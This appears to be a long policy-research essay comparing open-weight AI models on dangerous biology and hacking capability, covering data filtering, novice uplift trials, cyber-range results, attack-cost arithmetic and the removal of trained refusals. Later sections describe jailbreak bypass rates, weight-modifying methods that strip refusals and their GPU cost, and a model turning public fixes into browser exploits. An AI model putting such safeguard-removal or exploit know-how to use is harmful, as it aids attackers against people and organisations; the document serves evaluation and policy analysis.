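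Guessing virology knowledge from general scores would have failed. GLM-5.2 and Inkling had the highest VCT scores, although Inkling trails Kimi K3 by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 24 on Terminal-Bench. GLM-5.3 scored below 52% on the VCT, behind GLM-5.2, so the post-training that more than doubled Z.ai's exploit score doesn't seem to have taught the model any virology. Five points on the VCT is only about five questions, so I would not read much into the order of the top few models, but general scores would have put Inkling far behind.

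Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers on the VCT and the two other multiple-choice tests. This probably had little effect on the scores, because even on World-Class Biology, where it counted refusals separately, Beam refused 4.9% of the time and only one model refused more often. The scores also describe the models as released and without web access. Web access raised gpt-oss's biology scores when OpenAI trained it for harm.

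### Leaving the knowledge out on purpose

The pairs in the table differ in many ways at once. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that problem by training several models that differed only in the biology text in their training data. Each model had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained the baseline model on unfiltered text, and for the others they first removed documents about biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine, a method called pretraining data filtering.

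Deep Ignorance describes a filter built from key terms that an AI model listed from 24,453 documents associated with WMDP. The filter kept any training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them. The strictest version removed all the rest, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version, used only in the last stage of training, sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

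O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models' knowledge with questions from WMDP. To stop the models from exploiting clues in the answers, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The filtered models did worse on these than the unfiltered one. In a harder format, where a model had to judge each answer separately without comparing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered and unfiltered models scored about the same on general tests of knowledge outside biology, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension.

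So the same developer, with the same computing budget, produced models that scored equally on general benchmarks but differed greatly in their knowledge of dangerous biology.

The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the WMDP documents, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of harmful material. It quickly became ineffective even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company adapting a model for harmless purposes might disable it by accident.

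But 10,000 steps is not much for a serious adversary. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed in the gpt-oss study would buy thousands of times as much computing. O'Brien and colleagues showed that restoring the knowledge takes far more computing than removing refusals, but they did not show that a well-funded group couldn't afford it.

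An easier way around the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the supplied text, so combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. However, no model withstood the combination of further training and supplied text.

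They point out that someone who can find the right paper for the model could have read it without the model, so the model adds less. This is a fair point about experts, but a beginner may need the explanation more than the paper, and a filtered model that is good at reading comprehension can still give one. Filtering should therefore help most where the knowledge is scattered or hard to find.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

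Later experiments have mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving related biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, with removing only the medical words and passages within them.

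An ordinary model trained with about 30 times less computing would predict medical text as poorly as the largest model filtered by document. For the largest model filtered by passage, the figure was more than 7,000 times less. This gap grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. The largest models filtered by passage scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects.

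Protein models gave a similar result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins, and that the effect was greater in larger models. This matters because developers usually release specialised biological models with open weights.

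*DETER* (2026) gives less reason to expect the effect of filtering to last. It also used medicine as a stand-in, in models of up to about a billion parameters. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, a filtered model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* had resisted 305 million tokens. The two results may not conflict, because predicting medical prose is easier than answering factual questions, and a model could recover the style of a subject before the facts. *DETER* proposes training the model against the unwanted text in addition to filtering, which raised the requirement to about 2.1 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the text the model had originally learned from.

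The models in these experiments are all much smaller than the ones developers are arguing about. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The trend with size is a reason to expect filtering to work at that scale, but larger models may also be better at piecing together what the filter missed.

Outsiders can't check whether filtering has already worked. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. Reflection AI says it filtered out personal data and sexual content, and that it will use detection tailored to individual harms in future training. This suggests that it did not specifically filter Beam's training data for dangerous biology, and Beam had the highest score on the Human Pathogen test. Two companies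 could make opposite choices about filtering out dangerous biology and publish nearly identical general scores, and buyers and regulators would not know about the difference.

### Whether knowledge scores predict real help

Tests of this kind matter only if a model that scores well would also help someone with bad intentions, which seems to be true for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people without a background in biology eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT and the Human Pathogen test. Ten participants from non-scientific fields took the written tests, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks. People with AI were about four times as accurate as people without it (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They often did worse than the AI models alone, so they did not get all the help the models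 could give.

A laboratory study gave a different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The researchers had chosen these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including the VCT.

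Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference could have been chance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

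This was a surprise. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues cite the survey's forecast of 12% success on the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models' mistakes also contributed to the result. One task required people to choose the right materials from a stock list before starting laboratory work. Hong and colleagues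 had recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials in the AI group asked for the right ones, but many had asked for wrong ones too. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is an upper estimate of how often a beginner with good advice would have succeeded.

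According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If they are right, the 2025 models held people back partly by giving wrong advice, and a new trial could find that newer models help more. Two models with the same VCT score could then also differ in how much they help a beginner, because beginners don't word their questions as carefully as the VCT does. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that models can already guide a motivated person. They want tests built around the steps of the whole task, which might show such differences.

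Reflection AI compared two open-weight models directly by asking 20 people without scientific training to spend five hours writing a plan to recreate a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and the trial involved no laboratory work. The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. But eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 earned 56 of that group's 66 points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps a novice. The trial was too small to support much more than that, or to show that the models are equal.

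*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger trial of planning, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 67 specialists judged them. The developer then strengthened the model's safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits set in advance. But nobody tried to carry out those plans either, and the laboratory trial suggests that much of the difficulty comes after planning.

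A laboratory trial would have to be very large to compare models precisely. If 6.6% of people finish the core tasks without AI, as in the 2025 trial, and a model multiplies that share by 1.4, a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is about twenty times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial comparing two good models would need even more people, because the difference between them would probably be smaller than the difference between either model and the internet alone.

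## Whether equal scores mean equal ability to carry out an attack

Whole cyberattacks are much easier to test than whole biological tasks. Evaluators can build a simulated network, give a model access to it and rerun the attack as often as their budget allows, whereas testing whether a model helps a beginner through a whole biological task requires a laboratory and hundreds of volunteers. Tests of whole cyberattacks matter for comparing open-weight models because an attacker has to complete the attack, and two models that do about equally well on single steps may differ greatly in how often they complete a whole one.

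### Why long attacks magnify small differences

The Last Ones, the cyber range that AISI uses, has 32 steps arranged in a sequence. Suppose a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attack. The model then finishes with probability

*P* = *p*^32.

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and that the chance of success at each step is independent of the others. A model that succeeds at 98% of steps would complete 52% of its attacks, and one that succeeds at 95% would complete 19%. An evaluator who tested only single steps might reasonably call these models equal, because their scores would be three points apart, but the first would complete the whole attack nearly three times as often.

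The formula leaves out retries. An agent can often see that a command has failed and try something else. If a model gets a second, independent try at every step, the 95% model fails both tries at only one step in 400. It then finishes 92% of its attacks and the 98% model finishes 99%, which narrows the gap to seven percentage points. A model's ability to notice and recover from its mistakes may therefore matter more than how often it gets a step right first time. In practice retries help less than this, because a model that has misunderstood a network once will often misunderstand it again.

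The formula also treats all the steps as equally hard. A model that succeeds 31 times out of 32 at every step of a 32-step attack finishes 36% of its attacks. A model that always succeeds at 31 of the steps but can never do the remaining one has the same average success per step, but it never finishes an attack, however many times it retries.

Real models do much worse on whole attacks than on single tasks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model, averaged 80% on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws and 79% on simulated network attacks. It completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of attacks with several dependent stages. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the scenarios also test whether a model chooses well when the attack could go several ways, and whether it recovers when the network is not in the state it expected.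 *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also found that leading models scored about 70% on security knowledge but succeeded only 20 to 40% of the time in multi-step contests where they had to attack and defend.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI ran both on seven general tests of maths, science and software, and their scores never differed by more than 2.1 percentage points. The table shows the results of three of those tests, followed by hacking results from CAISI and AISI.

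| Measure | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32, estimated from part of the test |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.5 |
| The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |
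| Price of a run on a range with 100 million tokens | About $46 | About $1.19 |

V4 Pro's lead on PortBench is too small to be meaningful, given margins of error of about five points for each model. Using a combined rating that includes hacking tests, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model about four months newer than the one it matched with V4 Pro. In June, Z.ai could have cited the general scores to claim that people could already download a model as good as GLM-5.2, but CAISI's rating would not have supported that claim.

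Both AISI hacking results come from its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI used 70 short tasks that it could also compare with older results, and gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels.

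On The Last Ones, each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. It started with access to the network and had to work through four sections of it. Compared with closed models, both open-weight models did worse here than on the short tasks. V4 Pro did worse than even Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking in its time. AISI found broadly the same on its other ranges, and the upper end of its four-to-seven-month estimate of the lag comes from the long attacks.

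These two models are a clear case of equal benchmark scores without equal dangerous capabilities. The length of the attack does not explain all of the difference, because V4 Pro was already behind on the short hacking tasks. But only the range showed that both models do worse when they have to sustain a long attack. AISI treats the range results as the weaker part of its evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

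AISI also warned against extending the estimate into the future. Open-weight models kept up with closed models' rapid gains in hacking in the months before February 2026, but the study couldn't show whether they would match the sharp April improvements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that CAISI later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, so the gap does not seem to have widened by September.

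### Weak hacking or weak planning

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens, on average, than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This looks more like a particular step it couldn't do than random slips, which we would expect to end runs all along the route. But an average over ten runs can hide a lot of variation. AISI cautioned that the results can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

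The distinction matters for open-weight models because an attacker can supply some of the planning from outside. Anthropic described an experiment with six older models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, one of them modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Working alone, none of the models completed a multi-stage attack on any network. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, stealing a single file. The researchers then added Incalmo, a software layer between the model and the network that let the model work in terms of larger goals. With Incalmo, and no change to the models themselves, models completed attacks on nine of the ten networks.

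If V4 Pro stalled on The Last Ones because it planned badly, a better harness might bring it close to GLM-5.2 without further training. If it lacked a hacking skill, a better harness would help much less. V4 Pro matched GLM-5.2 on PortBench, which is slight evidence against bad planning, because rewriting a whole program is also a long task. But attacking an unfamiliar network may require a different kind of planning, in which the model has to work out what the job is as it goes. AISI did not adapt its set-up to either model, and thinks it probably slightly underestimated the best that open-weight models can do.

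Attackers can also use several models together. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) compared V4 Pro with GLM-5.1 on ten scenarios in which the model had to find and exploit a flaw on its own. V4 Pro was weaker, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two models together could do more than GLM-5.1 alone.

This is a problem for the usual argument about marginal risk. A developer who shows that its new model is no better than a rival's has shown that an attacker gains nothing by switching to it, but the attacker may still gain by using both. In the notation used earlier, *R*(*S* + *m*) can exceed *R*(*S*) even when *m* is worse than a model already in *S*, provided that *m* solves some tasks that the others fail. To rule this out, evaluators would have to compare which tasks each model solves as well as how many. Ten scenarios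 are too few to show how large the effect is, but evaluators could make the comparison from the existing results for each task.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four publicly available closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the best of them finished six and seven runs out of ten.

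Under the simple formula, a model that finishes one run in ten succeeds at about 93% of single steps, and a model that finishes six or seven succeeds at 98 or 99%. These are rough estimates, because the formula ignores retries and differences between steps, but they show that a gap of five or six points on single steps would be enough to produce such different results. Ten runs are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes one run in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level. The average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparison because every run contributes to it, including failed ones.

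The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They did not claim more, because The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers planted. AISI has since built a harder test, Zero Energy, with no planted route. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved it, a result that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called "a significant step up in cyber capability". The strongest models can therefore succeed without a planted route, though one may still matter for weaker models.

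Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios in October 2026. According to Pogorelec, the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it started from one compromised application, reached internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, did best on short, clearly bounded tasks.

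If a scenario counts as completed when a model succeeds at least once, a model that succeeds once in many attempts scores the same as one that succeeds every time. The count can show that an attack is within a model's reach, but it can't show that two models are equally dangerous, since models with the same count could differ greatly in reliability. AsiaOne noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical.

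We can't tell from these results whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 is better at finishing an attack, because the two models faced different tests. GLM-5.3 has higher exploit scores, which suggests it is better. But an attacker may rarely need to write a new exploit to get through a company network, and can often use stolen passwords and badly configured machines instead. On such a network, persistence and careful planning could matter more than exploit writing, where GLM-5.3 has its clearest lead.

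### What an attack costs

AISI estimated the cost of its tests from developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens on a range would cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much.

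Cheap runs can make up for low reliability. In the simple example above, the 98% model needs four runs to have a 90% chance of completing at least one attack, and the 95% model needs eleven. If *c* is the price of a run and *q* is the chance that the run succeeds, the average cost of a successful attack is

*c* / *q*.

An attacker can buy one run of GLM-5.2 or about 39 runs of V4 Pro for $46. V4 Pro is therefore the cheaper way to attack a given network if it succeeds more than one thirty-ninth as often as GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 succeeds 20% of the time, V4 Pro needs to succeed only about 0.5% of the time. But if V4 Pro cannot do one of the steps at all, it will fail however many runs the attacker buys.

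*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why AI agents threaten people whom skilled hackers used to ignore. Tailoring an attack to one victim takes expertise and time, so defenders have tended to assume that criminals can't afford to do it for many victims. An agent can try thousands of targets, and the attacker can make money even if very few attempts succeed. On average, an attempt is profitable when its chance of success, *q*, is greater than its cost, *c*, divided by the value of a successful attack, *V*. For a victim worth $1,000, a $46 run has to succeed 4.6% of the time to break even, and a $1.19 run only 0.12%.

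On these figures, V4 Pro could be more dangerous to a large number of small, poorly protected organisations, while GLM-5.2 could be more dangerous to a well-protected one. Ranking the models by hacking skill alone or by price alone would miss this difference.

The prices are less reliable than the test results. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers and warned that real costs may vary. DeepSeek can also change its own price at any time. A criminal who pays DeepSeek $1.19 is using the company's own service, where it could notice and close the account. To avoid this, the criminal has to pay for hardware to run a private copy, or find a host that doesn't monitor use. Outside a simulated network, a failed attempt may also alert the victim, a risk that token prices don't include.

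### Whether the ability has turned into harm

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other developers to build similar models soon. Its trusted partners used the time before then to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In their warning about GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had now arrived, but accepted that defenders could use them too.

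In early October, Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and argued that the model had reached the level that supposedly made Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but that it would have sped up existing trouble rather than created a new level of risk. He regarded the warnings about open-weight models as a prediction that people could now check against events.

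So many serious software flaws became public later in October 2026, including some in the software-hosting platform GitLab, that people began to speak of a "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he still largely stood by his earlier argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for what he now expected, which was that the industry would be forced to make expensive changes to how it handles software. He added that he isn't a security expert and that a flaw is only one part of an attack.

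The wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a flaw disclosed along with a fix may never harm anyone. Lambert thought that security teams working at full capacity could be a sign that the system was working.

A direct test of GLM-5.3 against a real product appeared the same day. Fixes for flaws in open-source software often appear in public code before users receive them, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 do this with Firefox. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have stolen files from a user who merely visited a malicious page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

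This is stronger evidence of danger than an ExploitBench score, because the browser's protections were in place and the software was in everyday use. It also shows the kind of persistence that long attacks need. When the browser blocked its first approach, GLM-5.3 added stages, worked out why attempts had crashed and dropped approaches that weren't working. Against the most recent versions, it also relied on a flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

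However, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment and running preliminary trials. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with few resources, but such a person might never get as far as the $1,000 attack. Epoch AI spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without success. Ament and colleagues did not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also made no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders. The experiment doesn't show what GLM-5.3 added beyond the models already available, because that would require making the same attempts with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

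On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials were seeing a surge in discovered flaws but not yet a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The two reports are compatible because the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses used in the later attacks were new. It also said that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

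So far this looks more like the acceleration Lambert predicted than a new kind of attack. It doesn't refute Fasano and colleagues, who wrote about what malicious actors could now do, not what they had already done. A capable group also has good reason to keep a working exploit secret. The strongest evidence against Lambert would be a series of attacks by groups using new exploits that they previously could not have written.

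### What can be attributed to a particular model

The NCSC did not single out GLM-5.3 in its account. It attributed the falling cost of attacks to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies host, so some of the attacks may have used closed models. The agency named Artex as the most prominent framework, but such frameworks are harnesses, and an attacker can usually swap in a different model.

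The timing also doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 caused the rise. Z.ai published the model's weights on 28 August and the rise began in September, as we would expect if GLM-5.3 had caused it. But Moonshot AI had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights in late July, V4 Pro had been cheap since the spring, and the frameworks were spreading at the same time. And if the attackers were using old weaknesses, most of them probably didn't need GLM-5.3's unusual skill at writing exploits, and a weaker, cheaper model might have worked just as well.

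To blame an attack on a particular model's release, investigators would have to show that the attackers used that model and that the attack would have failed or cost much more with another model they could have downloaded. Evaluators could help with the second question, which is one of marginal risk, by rerunning a reconstructed attack with several models. Showing which model the attackers used is harder. The provider of a hosted model has accounts and records to search, but the developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with their own copies, so investigators may need to seize the attackers' machines. Public cases will therefore tend to involve closed models even if attackers use open-weight ones more often.

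## Whether stripping safeguards makes rival models equal

People who run private copies of an open-weight model can also remove its trained refusals. Some researchers conclude that evaluators should ignore refusals when comparing open-weight models, because one person can remove them and post the result online for others. On this view, a careful developer and a careless one have released equally dangerous models if the models are equally capable. Others reply that removing refusals takes skill, time and money that many would-be criminals lack, and that many people use copies hosted by companies, where the refusals are still in place.

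Both sides accept that a determined person can remove a model's refusals, so they disagree mostly about how hard this is and how many people would do it.

### How often released models refuse

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three released models from DeepSeek and four from American companies (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss). When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%, according to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

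Of the four American models, only gpt-oss has public weights, so it is the one to compare with R1-0528, but the summary gives no separate figure for it. If the 8% is a plain average of all four models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, which is possible only if the other three answered none. R1-0528 therefore probably answered at least three times as many requests as gpt-oss.

GLM-5.2 is harder to classify. In July 2026, CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no such purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded the biology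 answers for willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer could count as a failure to refuse.

The non-profit SaferAI got a starker result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. These results are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks looked more like CAISI's exploit tasks than its openly malicious requests. Refusal rates depend heavily on how malicious a request sounds, so two models that refuse openly malicious requests equally often could behave differently when an attacker asks for what looks like ordinary security work.

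Defenders also need models that will do such work, so a low refusal rate on it is not simply carelessness. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A model that refused every exploit task would have been less useful to the company.

The comparisons with American models also combine the effects of refusal training and filters. CAISI tested the closed models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters switched on, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with nothing added. This fairly represents what a misuser would face in each case. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's refusal training is better than Z.ai's, because some of the difference comes from filters that a downloaded model wouldn't include.

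Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 raise the same difficulty. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a post on a personal technology blog, Vonk (2026) breaks down the bypass rates of 64% to 100% that Fasano and colleagues reported. Anthropic tried three methods, 50 times per variant. Deceiving the model about the situation worked 64% of the time. A method that needs more control over the running model worked 92% of the time, and one that changes the weights worked every time. Anthropic's service allows only the deception, and Claude refused when Anthropic tried it. Much of Claude's advantage comes from Anthropic keeping the weights, so the result is no evidence that Claude's refusals would last if Anthropic published the weights.

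For someone with a private copy, even the 64% method may be enough. If attempts were independent, at least one in three tries would succeed 95% of the time, and no company would notice the failures. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that refuses a request despite a cover story will often refuse it again.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Vonk reports that Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals using about 2,200 hours of GPU time, which cost roughly $4,400. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200.

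These sums are small compared with the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed for its simulated adversary in the gpt-oss study. Anthropic paid less than half a percent of $1 million to remove a model's safeguards. Removing safeguards is also far cheaper than training a model to be better at something dangerous, so an attacker who can't afford the training may easily afford the removal.

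Most people wouldn't have to pay even that, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Z.ai's two-week delay, during which only selected security partners had access according to Axios, did not prevent this. Vonk points out that, despite the delay, Anthropic could be right that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards, because people could remove any refusals Z.ai had added. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed.

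Removal costs matter much more to some attackers than to others. Suppose an attacker pays *r* once to remove a model's refusals and then carries out *N* successful attacks. With *c* the price of a run and *q* its chance of success, as before, the average cost of a successful attack is

*c* / *q* + *r* / *N*.

Epoch AI's successful attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each in computing. An attacker who also spent $4,400 on removing refusals would pay $5,400 for a single attack, but only $1,044 each for a hundred. Refusals could therefore deter somebody with one target and a small budget, but hardly affect a criminal business. If somebody has already published a stripped copy, *r* is close to zero for both.

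Vonk regards the data-centre hardware needed to run GLM-5.3 as the real remaining barrier, though an attacker can rent it. The original and the stripped copy need the same hardware, so this barrier is no evidence that refusals slow anyone down. A smaller model that runs on a laptop would not have this barrier.

### How much more dangerous models become without refusals

Removing refusals makes a model comply with more requests but doesn't add to its capabilities, so how dangerous the stripped model is depends on the capabilities it already had. Dombrowski and colleagues built the Safety Gap Toolkit to measure how dangerous models are once their safeguards are removed.

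An ideal test would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They used two substitutes. The first is the share of about 1,100 harmful requests, on biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, that a model answers instead of refusing. The second is its accuracy on the harmless questions of WMDP. They multiplied the two:

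*E* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is accuracy, *w* is willingness and *E* is what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference in *E* between the released model and the stripped one.

In biology, the released Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the stripped ones answered up to 95%. Stripping hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model (one billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). As a result, the released models mostly looked equally harmless whatever their size, with *E* below 0.05, while larger stripped models were more dangerous than smaller ones.

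One exception shows that a regulator who compares only the released versions can misjudge which model is most dangerous. Llama 3.3 70B was much more willing to answer harmful requests than the other Llama models. As released, it was the most dangerous of them, ahead of the 405B model, which is nearly six times its size. After Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards, *E* rose with size and the 405B model overtook the 70B.

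The formula probably understates the effect of size. Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Subtracting those 25 points and rescaling to 100% lowers the smallest model's score from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%. The largest model's score is then about twice the smallest's, rather than about one and a half times. The work on data filtering also found that WMDP questions can contain clues to their answers, so some of the smallest model's 40% may not reflect knowledge either.

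Stripping a model's safeguards can make it less capable. One of the two methods that Dombrowski and colleagues used made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, according to an AI judge, although larger models lost less. The other method caused no noticeable loss. The damage did not show up in scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test, so an evaluator who relied on such tests could overrate a badly stripped model.

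The study also covers only two families of models, and it tests whether a model can answer harmless questions, not whether its dangerous advice would work. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on the eight processors they had, so they stripped the safeguards from a compressed copy of the largest model, the 405B, separately and with only one method. Size was a practical obstacle for a small research group in July 2025. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that it had stripped the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, for the price of a used car.

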